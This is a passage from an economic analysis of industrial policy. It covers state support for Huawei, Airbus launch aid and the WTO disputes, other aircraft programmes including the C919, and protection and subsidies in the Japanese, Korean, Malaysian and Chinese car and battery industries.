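Huawei, ZTE, Great Dragon and Datang all had access to the protected Chinese market, and Great Dragon and Datang started with closer ties to the government. Great Dragon had largely disappeared by the early 2000s, and Datang remained small. ZTE became one of the world's five largest makers of mobile networks, but was well behind Huawei. Protection and state orders therefore cannot explain why Huawei did better than the others. They may still have been necessary, because no Chinese manufacturer of similar size grew up without them.

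### State credit, tax relief and Huawei's own research

State banks helped Huawei mainly by lending to its customers. In the late 1990s the China Construction Bank financed purchases of Chinese equipment. The China Development Bank later offered credit lines of $10 billion in 2004 and $30 billion in 2009, mostly for customers abroad. Suppose a telephone company in a poor country borrows $100 million for five years to buy a network, at 4 percent interest instead of the 8 percent a commercial bank would charge. It saves $4 million a year, which is worth about $16 million when it signs the contract. A competitor without such a loan would have to cut its price by 16 percent to match the offer. If no commercial bank would lend, the competitor would probably lose the sale at any price.

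In December 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* estimated that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in state support. About $46 billion of this was loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders. The newspaper also counted up to $25 billion in tax savings between 2008 and 2018, $1.6 billion in grants and $2 billion in discounts on land. Huawei replied that research subsidies from all governments had been less than 0.3 percent of its revenue over the previous ten years, and that other companies could claim the same tax relief.

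Huawei's percentage leaves out tax relief and credit, which were much larger than the grants. The newspaper's total includes loans at their full value, although borrowers have to repay them and may never use a full credit line. On the terms in the example, $46 billion of loans would contain a subsidy of about $7 billion, and the total would be closer to $36 billion. Neither figure includes any extra that Chinese operators paid because the government steered them towards domestic suppliers. In 2013 the European Commission prepared to investigate whether China was subsidising mobile network equipment, but it dropped the case after Ericsson, fearing retaliation in China, opposed it.

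The estimated tax savings would equal roughly a third of the about $70 billion that Huawei spent on research over the decade to 2018, and the company had to fund the rest from sales. From the late 1990s it paid IBM to reorganise its product development. Huawei had already invested heavily in W-CDMA when China delayed its 3G licences, so it had to look for customers abroad, where it competed directly with Ericsson and Nokia. Some of its early progress was less creditable. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, sued it in 2003 for copying software, and Huawei withdrew the disputed code before the two companies settled.

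TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector* gives the company almost a third of the world market in 2025. It attributes this both to a captive home market and to the high opinion that operators have of Huawei's technology. In the first half of 2026 Huawei was again the largest supplier, followed by Nokia and Ericsson, according to estimates by the research firm Dell'Oro in IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026). Outside China, Huawei gained share, while Nokia and Ericsson together lost about 3 percentage points. In mobile radio equipment alone, Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* reports that those three firms, ZTE and Samsung had 96 percent of the market. Dell'Oro's estimates for the first half of 2025, published in TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in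 global telecom equipment market*, give a share for each company:

| Supplier | World | World outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 31% | 21% |
| Nokia | 13% | 17% |
| Ericsson | 12% | 16% |
| ZTE | 10% | 4% |
| Cisco | 4% | 6% |
| Ciena | 4% | 4% |
| Samsung | 2% | 3% |

If Nokia and Ericsson sold almost nothing in China, these shares imply that China was about a quarter of the world market and that Huawei earned roughly half of its telecom equipment revenue there. ZTE earned considerably more than half of its revenue there. Huawei would therefore be among the largest suppliers even without its home market, despite being shut out of the United States and several other rich countries. American export controls have since restricted its access to advanced chips, including AI chips.

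### The four yardsticks

South Korea and China built telecom equipment industries from almost nothing, while GSM strengthened an industry that Europe already had. Minitel created a market for online services in France, but few Minitel businesses became important on the web.

Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia reached the technology frontier, as did Samsung and LG in mobile phones. South Korea's TDX was a good telephone exchange, but it came after those of the leading manufacturers. France's Minitel was an advanced public service for its time, though its terminals were designed to be simple and cheap.

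It is hardest to judge whether Huawei and ZTE could survive without aid, because their state credit and preferential treatment at home never ended. Ericsson and Nokia have competed for decades without a protected market, although Nokia had to sell its phone business in 2014. Samsung still makes phones and network equipment, but LG stopped making phones in 2021.

The TDX was probably worth its cost, and CDMA research was cheap compared with the exports that followed, even after royalties. GSM needed little public money because operators and manufacturers paid for most of the development. Nobody can judge whether support for Huawei was worth its cost without knowing how much Chinese telephone users paid for equipment that their operators might have bought more cheaply abroad.

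## Launch money for airliners

A company that wants to make large airliners has to spend billions of dollars before it delivers one, whereas Huawei could begin with small telephone exchanges for country towns and grow from there. The airliner maker also sells its first few planes at a loss because its workers are still learning to build them. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, reproduce an American government estimate that the unit cost of a hypothetical 150-seat jet falls by almost 29 percent with each doubling of output over the first ten aircraft, and by 19 percent per doubling after the fiftieth.

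Volume matters just as much for development costs. Baldwin and Krugman assume that a wide-body jet (one with two aisles) cost $1.5 billion to develop and sold for about $50 million in 1984. On those figures, development adds $15 million to the cost of each aircraft if the maker sells 100, but only $2.5 million if it sells 600. The world market can therefore support very few makers. In the early 1970s Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas brought out similar three-engine jets. Both lost heavily, and Lockheed gave up making airliners.

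A successful airliner sells for about twenty years, so a company that misjudges a design may not survive to try again. Banks are wary of such risks, but governments take them for jobs, prestige and defence, and sometimes in the hope of sharing the profits that few makers can earn.

### The entry game

The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in the 1980s that a subsidy could capture those profits for the country that paid it. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) explains the idea with a game in which Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to build a new jet. All the customers live in other countries, and the market can support only one of the two firms.

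| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Boeing has a head start and commits first. Airbus would then lose 5 by building, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100. But suppose Europe promises, before Boeing commits, to pay Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus would then earn 5 if Boeing also builds and 110 if it doesn't, so Airbus will build either way. Boeing would lose 5 by building, so it stays out. Europe pays 10 and Airbus earns 110, a net gain of 100 for Europe.

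The argument for the subsidy works only if Europe knows the payoffs. If Boeing has lower costs and would earn 5 even with Airbus in the market, it will build anyway. Airbus then loses 5 before the subsidy, and so does Europe as a whole, because the subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to Airbus. With Krugman's numbers, which he invented to illustrate the point, Europe risks 5 to win 100, so the subsidy still looks worthwhile unless the chance of Boeing staying is above 95 percent. If sharing the market would instead cost Airbus 50, and having it alone would earn 30, the subsidy is a bad bet once that chance exceeds 37.5 percent.

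If the United States responds by paying Boeing 10 as well, both companies build the airliner and each country loses 5. The United States would have done slightly better by giving up the market, but few governments would abandon Boeing to avoid that loss. Krugman thought the likely gains from such policies were too small to justify the risk of a trade war. He added that if the market could support four or five makers, competition would pass most of the subsidy on to foreign customers.

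### How governments launched Airbus

In 1970 Boeing had 60 percent of the world market and Douglas 26 percent, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a case study by a group that favours industrial policy. European manufacturers could build good aircraft but sold few of them. Two 1970s jets, the French Mercure and the German VFW-614, had only ten deliveries each.

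France, West Germany and Britain began to study a joint wide-body airliner in 1965, and in 1967 they agreed to pay the whole cost of developing it, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. The British government withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed to make the wings. Airbus Industrie, formed in 1970, was a partnership of national manufacturers. Each government lent money to its own manufacturers, and the work went to the countries that provided the money. Spain joined in 1971 and Britain returned in 1979.

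The loans became known as launch aid. The government lends money to develop an aircraft and is repaid from its sales. METI (2012), Japan's trade ministry, defines launch aid as a low-interest loan that the borrower need not repay if sales fall short of a set number. Suppose a government lends $1 billion and will receive $1.5 billion after ten years if the aircraft succeeds, and nothing if it fails. With a 60 percent chance of success, the expected repayment is $900 million, less than the government lent. A private lender who took the same risk and wanted to earn an average of 8 percent a year would ask for $3.6 billion if the aircraft succeeded. Because most of the subsidy lies in the risk the government takes, European ministers could call launch aid a loan while Boeing called it a gift.

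The first Airbus, the A300, entered service in 1974. Airlines took 57 in the first five years, and at one point Airbus went more than a year without an order. In 1977 it lent four aircraft to the American airline Eastern Air Lines for six months. Eastern liked them and bought 23. Deliveries rose to 46 in 1982, then fell by more than half the next year as Boeing's competing 767 reached the market. Airbus lost money until about 1990.

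A private company could hardly have lasted that long. In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, the A300 loses money even if its investors charge no interest. The governments kept paying and added other help. Germany, for example, guaranteed its manufacturer against a fall in the dollar, the currency in which airlines pay. Klepper (1994), in *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry*, estimates European support since 1970 at no less than $11 billion to $12 billion, and cites American estimates of up to $20 billion.

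### Overtaking Boeing

Airbus became a serious competitor with the A320, a single-aisle jet that entered service in 1988. It had electronic flight controls, which no Boeing airliner had at the time. Britain lent £250 million for the A320's wings and got the money back with royalties. In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time, and in 2025 the A320 family passed the Boeing 737 as the most delivered jetliner in history.

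Some of Airbus's success came from Boeing's mistakes. Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025, a period that began with the worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. The European governments can take most of the credit for there being a second large airliner maker, but much less for how far it leads.

The governments also helped pay for a failure, the A380, a double-deck aircraft for more than 500 passengers that was supposed to end the Boeing 747's monopoly in the largest airliners. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001) reports that France, Germany and Britain expected to cover about a third of its $12 billion development cost. Airbus forecast that airlines would need 1,500 aircraft of this size over twenty years, while Boeing thought they would need about 700. The paper estimates from past sales that Airbus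 would sell 760 at a 20 percent discount, and that the A380 would take more customers from Airbus's own A330 and A340 than from the 747.

Airbus delivered 251 A380s before it ended production in 2021. Even Boeing, which had reason to be pessimistic, had overestimated the market, so a ministry could hardly have known the payoffs in advance. Because repayment depended on deliveries, the governments that had lent the money shared the loss. Germany had lent €942 million and was still owed about €600 million when Airbus announced in 2019 that production would end.

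### Who gained from Airbus

Baldwin and Krugman compared a world with the A300 to one in which Boeing sold the 767 without competition. In their main case, Airbus's entry had these effects, in billions of 1974 dollars at an interest rate of 5 percent:

| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| European aircraft users | +1.43 |
| European taxpayers | −1.47 |
| American aircraft users | +2.30 |
| Boeing | −5.28 |
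| Aircraft users elsewhere | +1.81 |

In Baldwin and Krugman's model, Europe roughly broke even because it gained from cheaper aircraft. The subsidy did not keep Boeing out, so the A300 never earned the monopoly profits at stake in Krugman's game. The United States lost about $3 billion on balance. These estimates are sensitive to the assumptions. Europe gains about $0.5 billion at 3 percent interest but loses $0.9 billion at 10 percent. The result also depends on how strongly airlines respond to prices, which Baldwin and Krugman partly had to guess. The model covers only the A300 and the 767, so it leaves out the A320.

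Damien Neven and Paul Seabright simulated the whole Airbus range in 1995 and reached a more favourable result, expecting Europe to earn a positive return, largely at the expense of the American makers. They estimated that airlines gained little, because dividing sales among more makers raised each maker's costs and offset much of the benefit of competition. The two studies therefore disagree about both the source and the size of Europe's gain. Airbus went on to earn large profits, which supports Neven and Seabright on that point, but nobody has observed what Boeing would have charged as a monopolist.

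Irwin and Pavcnik studied how aircraft prices changed after 1992, when the United States and Europe agreed to limit direct support to 33 percent of development costs and to require repayment on each aircraft sold. In their revised estimates, prices rose by about 3.7 percent, consistent with a 5 percent increase in the makers' costs. Airlines had apparently been getting part of the subsidy through lower prices. But the study compares prices before and after the agreement without a control group of unaffected aircraft, so other changes in the early 1990s could have raised prices too. Irwin and Pavcnik also did not estimate the overall gain or loss.

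### The WTO cases against both makers

The United States abandoned the 1992 agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization, and Europe responded with a complaint about Boeing. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that launch aid had seriously harmed American interests. The US Trade Representative's *WTO Appellate Body confirms landmark decision* counts about $15 billion of such aid, covering every Airbus model. This figure overstates the subsidy because it counts the loans at face value. The European Commission's *WTO Airbus Case* (2011) stressed that German, Spanish and British support for the A380 was not a prohibited export subsidy under the ruling, so governments did not have to abolish this kind of loan.

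The WTO also found that Boeing had received at least $5.3 billion in improper support, mainly through NASA research contracts and tax breaks. In 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 they allowed Europe to do the same to about $4 billion of American goods.

Neven and Sykes (2014) argue in *United States Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* that the judges misunderstood how airlines buy aircraft, which is by negotiating each sale privately. If Boeing can build a jet for $50 million and Airbus for $55 million, Boeing wins by asking slightly less than $55 million. A $2 million subsidy adds to Boeing's profit but changes neither the price nor the winner. The same subsidy would decide the sale if it cut Boeing's cost from $56 million to $54 million. The size of a subsidy is therefore a poor guide to the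 damage it does to a competitor.

The United States and the EU suspended their tariffs in 2021 for five years, and in mid-2026 EU governments agreed to extend their suspension (Corry, 2026, *EU extends tariff waiver on US aircraft and parts*). But the dispute has already resumed. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, which is owned by the EU's member states, announced a record €3 billion in financing for Airbus's research. *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (Naharnet, 2026) reports that the US trade representative complained of receiving "no details about this loan", and that the EU denied it was a trade-distorting subsidy. Airbus is now larger than Boeing, so it no longer needs such help to survive, but it has never had to develop a full range of aircraft without it.

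### Concorde, SpaceJet, Indonesia and Embraer

| Aircraft | Main backer | Cost | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | Britain and France | Over £1 billion for development | 14 |
| N-250 | Indonesia | Several hundred million dollars | None |
| ERJ-145 family | Embraer, with state loans and foreign partners | About $300 million for development | About 1,200 |
| SpaceJet | Mitsubishi, with some state money | About ¥1 trillion ($7.5 billion) | None |
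| A380 | Airbus, with launch aid | $12 billion planned, and far more in the end | 251 |

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, expecting development to cost £150 million to £170 million. A new British government wanted to cancel in 1964, but the treaty gave neither country a right to withdraw, and the government's lawyers warned that France could sue. Airlines held options on more than 70 aircraft but dropped them in the 1970s as fuel prices rose and countries banned supersonic flight over land. Only the two national airlines took any. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, so it advanced the technology frontier if judged on performance alone. It failed commercially because few routes could fill 100 very expensive seats.

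In Indonesia, the engineer B.J. Habibie ran the state aircraft company from 1976 while also serving as minister for research. The company learned to build small Spanish transports under licence, then developed one jointly with the Spanish firm CASA that sold reasonably well to air forces. Habibie also wanted a wholly Indonesian aircraft, and the result was the N-250, a propeller aircraft for 50 to 70 passengers that first flew in 1995. It was partly funded by about $185 million that President Suharto had taken from a reforestation fund. The company had built two prototypes by January 1998, when the International Monetary Fund required an end to state funding as a condition of its rescue during the Asian financial crisis. The crisis ended the N-250 project, but the aircraft's prospects were already poor because regional airlines were starting to buy small jets.

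Many of those jets came from Brazil. The government founded Embraer in 1969, after almost twenty years of training aircraft engineers at an air force institute, and the air force ordered the company's first propeller aircraft. Embraer bought its engines and electronics abroad and concentrated on design and assembly. The United States certified Embraer's first airliner in 1978, which opened the largest market for small aircraft. In the late 1980s, Embraer and an Argentine partner developed the CBA-123, an advanced 19-seat aircraft that was so expensive nobody bought it. Embraer nearly went bankrupt, and in 1994 the government sold control to private investors but kept a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions.

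Both private owners and the state contributed to Embraer's recovery, though it is often taken as proof that private owners run such companies better. The new owners cut costs and brought in foreign suppliers, who paid part of the development cost of the ERJ-145 in return for a share of the sales. But Embraer had begun designing that aircraft in 1989, under state ownership, and the state continued to offer its customers cheap export credit after privatization. The WTO later ruled against that credit and against some of Canada's support for Embraer's competitor Bombardier. Embraer has since delivered more than 1,700 larger regional jets. It succeeded partly by staying out of Boeing's and Airbus's main market.

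Japan's SpaceJet, a regional jet, was largely a private project. The government contributed about ¥50 billion, a small part of what Mitsubishi eventually spent. Mitsubishi launched the programme in 2008 and planned to start deliveries in 2013. It had made wings for Boeing, but proving to regulators that a whole aircraft is safe takes different expertise, and Japan had not certified an airliner of its own since the 1960s. Mitsubishi had to redesign the wiring and move electronic equipment after the aircraft had flown. The larger model also exceeded the weight limits that American pilots' unions had negotiated for regional airlines. After six delays, Mitsubishi cancelled the programme in 2023.

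Airbus and Embraer both built aircraft that many foreign airlines needed, while Concorde suited only a few routes. Airbus's managers also had more freedom to please customers than most state companies allow. They made the A300 smaller than the governments had planned and chose an American engine over one proposed by Rolls-Royce, which contributed to Britain's departure from the project. Works in Progress attributes Airbus's success mainly to this attention to customers. Habibie, by contrast, both ran Indonesia's IPTN and was the official who should have supervised it. Yet Embraer succeeded early on under state control, and the SpaceJet failed under commercial control. Even with its experience, Airbus misjudged demand for the A380. Certification is a separate obstacle, because a company cannot sell an airliner that fails it, however strong the demand.

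### China's C919

China founded the state-owned company COMAC in 2008 to compete with the A320 and the 737. COMAC delivered the first C919 to an airline in December 2022, about six years late. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received $49 billion to $72 billion in state-related support. The estimate includes support for a smaller jet, and much of it was investment and credit, so it is not directly comparable with launch aid.

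COMAC had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, according to *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. COMAC had once planned to deliver 75 in 2025 alone, but it cut that target to 25 and still missed it. All but one of the 43 went to China's three largest airlines, which the state controls. These airlines do at least use the C919 regularly, flying each one 3.2 times a day on average, compared with 3.7 for the A320.

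A lack of demand is not holding COMAC back. Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026) reports that COMAC announced deals for 210 more C919s on 7 December 2026, all with Chinese buyers. The leasing company SPDB accounted for 100 of them. These orders are weak evidence of what airlines would choose for themselves. The same day, China Southern selected engines for 63 new Airbus jets, according to Wu's *Zhuhai Airshow Day 1* (2026).

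The C919's engines come from CFM, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran, and many of the plane's electronic systems are also Western. In 2025 Washington suspended exports of the engines for several weeks. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's total deliveries fell by 35 percent in 2026, as trade tensions restricted its access to engines and electronics. Embraer also relied on foreign suppliers, but Brazil was not a strategic rival of the suppliers' home countries. China is developing its own engine, but it has not yet powered a C919 in airline service.

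Foreign sales also depend on approval by foreign regulators. China certified the C919 in 2022, and Air China began the first international route, to Mongolia, in August 2026. According to a headline in *Comac erhält Großaufträge für C919* (2026), Europe's aviation safety agency has carried out test flights. It has not yet approved the aircraft, and its director said in 2025 that approval would take another three to six years. Replacing the Western engines would protect COMAC from American export controls. But regulators would have to certify the new engine, and foreign airlines would have to trust an engine with no service record.

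## Protection, competition and export tests in the car industry

An airliner maker has to sell abroad to cover its development costs, but a carmaker can survive for decades on a protected home market. Japan, South Korea and Malaysia kept out most imported cars while local firms learned to build their own. Toyota, Honda and Hyundai became some of the world's largest carmakers, but Malaysia's Proton sold few cars abroad and eventually needed a Chinese partner. China let foreign carmakers in if they shared ownership with local firms, and later spent heavily on electric cars.

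| Industry | Competition at home | Pressure to export | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1950s and 1960s | About ten makers | Encouragement, few firm targets | Several world leaders |
| South Korea, 1974–97 | Two to four makers | Government targets | One world leader, several bankruptcies |
| Malaysia, from 1983 | One favoured maker, later two | Very little | Local sales only |
| China, petrol cars | Dozens of makers, led by joint ventures | Little until about 2020 | Large volumes, no technical leader |
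| China, electric cars | Up to 200 makers | Little until about 2020 | World leadership, thin profits |

### Japan's failed mergers

In 1950 the governor of the Bank of Japan argued that Japan should not try to build a car industry, because foreign cars were better and cheaper. The trade ministry, MITI, disagreed, and limited imports until 1965 and foreign investment until 1971. From 1952 it let several firms assemble European cars under licence if they learned to make the parts themselves. The state also lent parts makers nearly $50 million at low interest between 1956 and 1966, according to Dartmouth's *The Titans and the State*.

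MITI had less success in deciding who should make cars. It feared that Japan had too many carmakers for any of them to reach an efficient size. In 1955 it considered choosing one company to build a cheap "people's car", but dropped the idea when the industry objected. In May 1961 it proposed three groups of two or three makers, one each for mass-produced cars, sports and luxury cars, and minicars. The plan covered only existing carmakers. WapCar's *This tiny Honda S360 is founder Soichiro's middle finger to Japan’s MITI* says this enraged Soichiro Honda, whose company made motorcycles. Honda rushed to get a small truck and a sports car on sale in 1963, before any law could stop him. Banks and other industries also disliked the powers that MITI wanted, and parliament never passed the bill to grant them.

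MITI's worry about size was reasonable in 1961, but production soon grew enough to resolve it. Japan made about 165,000 cars in 1960 and 3.2 million in 1970, enough for several efficient producers. The ministry did get one large merger, between Nissan and Prince in 1966. By 1967 Japan had passed West Germany to become the world's second-largest car producer, according to Toyota's *Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital*.

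Honda also opposed import limits, arguing that they would keep Japanese products inferior, as the Association for Asian Studies' *Honda Soichiro and the Rise of Japan’s Postwar Motor Vehicle Industry* recounts. He seems to have been wrong, or at least too pessimistic, because Japanese cars improved quickly behind the barriers. The rivalry between domestic carmakers, which MITI tried to reduce, was probably the reason. Toyota had to keep improving its cars because Nissan launched a competing model every few years, even if Japanese families could not buy a Volkswagen at a reasonable price.

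### Hyundai and Proton

South Korea also set export targets for its carmakers, and a firm's access to cheap credit depended partly on meeting them. In 1974 the government told carmakers to develop small cars built almost entirely from Korean parts. Hyundai hired a former British Leyland manager, bought a body design in Italy and engine technology from Mitsubishi, and began making the Pony at the end of 1975. It exported the first Ponys the next year, long before they could compete on quality.

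Korean buyers covered much of the loss on exported cars by paying high prices at home. If a car costs $3,500 to make and sells for $5,000 in a protected home market but only $2,200 abroad, the profit on ten cars sold at home covers the loss on eleven exported ones. Such exports do not prove that a firm is competitive, but they let Korean carmakers produce more cars than the home market would buy and learn about defects from foreign customers. Hyundai sold almost 169,000 cars in the United States in 1986, its first year there. Many broke down, and its American sales fell from 264,000 in 1988 to about 90,000 ten years later. Hyundai responded by improving its engineering and offering a ten-year warranty. From 2022, Hyundai and Kia together ranked third among the world's carmakers by sales.

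The Korean government also withdrew support, though less consistently than admirers of its policy suggest. Shinjin, the largest carmaker of the late 1960s, got into financial trouble in the 1970s, and a state bank took over its stake and later passed it to Daewoo. That fits a policy of punishing failure, but in 1981 the government ordered Kia to stop making cars and concentrate on light trucks mainly because officials wanted fewer producers. It also tried to merge Hyundai with General Motors' Korean venture, but Hyundai refused to give up control, much as Honda had resisted MITI. In the 1990s banks lent far too much to Kia and Daewoo. Both collapsed around the time of the Asian financial crisis. Hyundai bought Kia, and General Motors bought most of Daewoo's car business.

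Malaysia started Proton in 1983 with Mitsubishi, which was also Hyundai's technical partner. A state company held 70 percent of Proton and the Mitsubishi group held 30 percent. Proton's first model, the 1985 Saga, was a modified Mitsubishi. Proton paid much less duty than its competitors on imported kits of parts, and tariffs on finished cars later reached 140 to 300 percent. By the early 1990s, it was selling more than two-thirds of the country's new cars.

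Proton had little reason to improve. The government did not make its protection depend on exports, and Mitsubishi did not want to help it compete in Mitsubishi's own foreign markets. The government also used Proton to build up suppliers owned by ethnic Malays, many of which had no other large customer and charged high prices. Proton introduced its own engine family only in 2004, thirteen years after Hyundai. As tariffs fell and tastes changed, its market share dropped to about 12 percent in 2017. In 2016 the government had lent it 1.5 billion ringgit (about $370 million) on condition that it find a foreign partner, and China's Geely then bought 49.9 percent of the company.

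South Koreans bought fewer cars in 1975 than Malaysians did in 1985, although Proton's weak performance is usually blamed on its small home market. But Korea had more people and its incomes grew faster, so Hyundai could expect a much larger home market. Malaysia's second national carmaker, Perodua, is a better comparison for Proton. It began in 1993 behind the same tariffs, and Japan's Daihatsu took control of its factories in 2001. Perodua has outsold Proton since 2006 by making cheap, reliable small cars, which shows that a protected Malaysian carmaker could be efficient. But unlike Hyundai, it relies on another company's designs and exports very little.

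### China's joint ventures

China tried to learn from foreign carmakers through joint ventures with Chinese state companies inside its own borders. American Motors formed the first in 1983 and Volkswagen followed in 1984, partly to avoid tariffs of around 250 percent. The early ventures mostly assembled imported kits, which taught the Chinese partners little. In 1994 the government banned kit assembly, required the ventures to set up research centres and use local parts, and limited the foreign share to 50 percent.

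*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) measured what those companies learned. It looks at what each car is relatively good at, rather than just comparing the quality of firms with and without a foreign partner, because the government had not chosen the partners at random. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) makes cars that use little fuel. If ownership ties pass on knowledge, Brilliance's own models should have relatively good engines and FAW's should have relatively good fuel economy, whatever their overall quality.

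The data come from J.D. Power, a market research company that surveyed car owners in China every year from 2001 to 2014 about faults and performance. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern among ventures from the 1980s and 1990s, when Chinese firms had too little experience with cars to choose partners for particular strengths. Knowledge seems to have spread mainly through workers who changed jobs and through shared suppliers, and hardly at all through patents.

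Ownership ties had a small total effect, accounting for 8.3 percent of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars. Defects in those cars fell from 485 per 100 vehicles in 2001–03 to 123 in 2014. If the percentage applies equally to defects, the ties account for about 30 of that 362-defect drop. Over the same period, defects at Chinese carmakers without foreign partners fell from 348 per 100 vehicles to 133. In an earlier version of the study, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated that the policy raised sales of the partners' own models by only 0.9 to 3.9 percent.

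These estimates leave out anything the whole industry learned from foreign factories, because the method compares Chinese firms with each other. That benefit may have been large, but China could have had it without the ownership rule by letting foreign carmakers build factories and hire local people. The government abolished the 50 percent limit on foreign ownership for passenger cars in 2022.

The rule also gave the state companies less reason to develop their own cars. They received a share of the profits, sometimes half or more, from Volkswagens and Buicks made in China, and a former industry minister compared the joint ventures to opium. SAIC and FAW, two of the largest state companies, did not launch their main in-house brands until 2006. Foreign partners also had reason to hold back their best technology from a future competitor. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) cites a report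 that General Motors did not want to share all its research on cleaner cars, though Volkswagen was more open. Meanwhile, the leading foreign makers kept improving engines and gearboxes they had been refining for decades.

China now exports petrol cars on a huge scale. Global Times' *China's NEV exports hit 606,000 units in October, up 140% year-on-year* (2026) gives figures that imply exports of almost 4.7 million conventional vehicles in the first ten months of 2026, about half of all vehicle exports. But these exports owe a good deal to spare factory capacity at home, where petrol-car sales in October were 45 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *China's Car Sales Fall for 13th Straight Month in October* (2026). Chery, the largest exporter, grew up with local-government backing and had no foreign partner in its early years. No Chinese company has displaced Toyota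 as the standard for petrol cars or hybrids.

### What China spent on electric cars

Electric cars let Chinese firms avoid much of that contest, because they have no combustion engine or complicated gearbox. Mazzocco (2023) told a US congressional commission that many established carmakers dismissed electric cars until recently, while Chinese competitors saw a chance to get past decades of foreign patents and experience. Public support coincided with rapid improvement in batteries, so the timing was partly lucky.

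CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), written by Scott Kennedy, who also estimated the support for COMAC, puts government support from 2009 to 2023 at $230.9 billion. Kennedy, in *China’s EV Sector*, divides it as follows:

| Type of support | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Exemption from the 10 percent sales tax | 117.6 |
| Rebates to buyers | 65.7 |
| Research and development | 25.0 |
| Government purchases | 18.0 |
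| Charging stations and other infrastructure | 4.5 |

About four-fifths of the money therefore reached the makers only when somebody bought a car. This partly guarded against subsidizing cars nobody wanted, though in 2016 the finance ministry found several companies claiming rebates for vehicles they had not built or sold. Kennedy's total may be too high or too low. China's tax office reported exemptions worth $17.2 billion in 2023, less than half of his estimate for that year. But his total omits cheap land, cheap loans, local governments' shareholdings and subsidies to battery makers. CATL, the largest battery maker, received $809 million in 2023. Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, as one would hope for an infant industry, and the national rebate ended that year.

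China's sales credits put pressure on carmakers that preferred to make petrol cars. From 2019 a carmaker needed credits equal to 10 percent of its petrol-car output, and the requirement later rose. A long-range electric car earned up to five credits, so a company that made 100,000 petrol cars had to make at least 2,000 electric ones or buy credits from a competitor. Joint ventures that had neglected electric cars had to buy credits, which gave makers such as BYD and Tesla extra income. Big cities also encouraged drivers to buy electric cars. In Shanghai, a licence plate for a petrol car could cost more than $10,000 at auction, while a plate for an electric car was free.

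### The battery rule

From 2016 to 2019, China's central government paid rebates only on cars whose batteries came from an approved list of suppliers, all of them Chinese. LG and Samsung had built battery factories in China, but carmakers there could no longer afford to use the two companies' batteries. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rule's effects.

Without data on battery costs, the study infers them from the prices of electric cars in 13 countries between 2013 and 2020, using a model of how carmakers and suppliers set prices. To isolate the effect of experience, it compares suppliers whose customers happened to receive more or less generous subsidies. Suppliers whose sales grew because of subsidies cut their costs faster, as expected if experience matters.

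Each doubling of a battery supplier's output cut its costs by 9.2 percent (7.5 percent in the study's first version). This is much less than the 22 percent that Goldberg and colleagues found for chips. But output doubled many times, and *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that experience accounted for 42 percent of the fall in battery costs. This learning also made buyer subsidies more effective. In the model, subsidies alone would have raised world sales of electric cars by 28 percent and learning alone by 95 percent, but together they raised them by 204 percent, because subsidised sales made batteries cheaper, which led to more sales.

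The rule moved production from Japanese and Korean suppliers to Chinese ones that were less efficient at the time. It cost Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea an estimated $7.64 billion in total. Chinese drivers also paid more for their cars. China's carmakers lost at first, then gained as local batteries became cheaper. The study finds that the same rule would have harmed China overall if the government had introduced it five years later. Each doubling of output takes more batteries than the last, so by 2021 diverting orders to Chinese firms would have brought smaller gains, while buyers would still have paid more.

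These estimates depend on Barwick and colleagues' model, including its assumptions about how firms bargain over prices. Still, the rule is one of the few cases of protection where the industry clearly reached the frontier. Fewer than 1 in 20 electric models outside China used Chinese batteries in 2019. In 2023 CATL had 36.8 percent of the world market, and in 2025 China made more than 80 percent of the world's battery cells.

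Support also seems to have encouraged invention. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues find in *Industrial Policies and Innovation* that carmakers and battery makers that received 10 percent more in financial incentives produced about 4 percent more innovations in electric vehicles.

### Competition without exit

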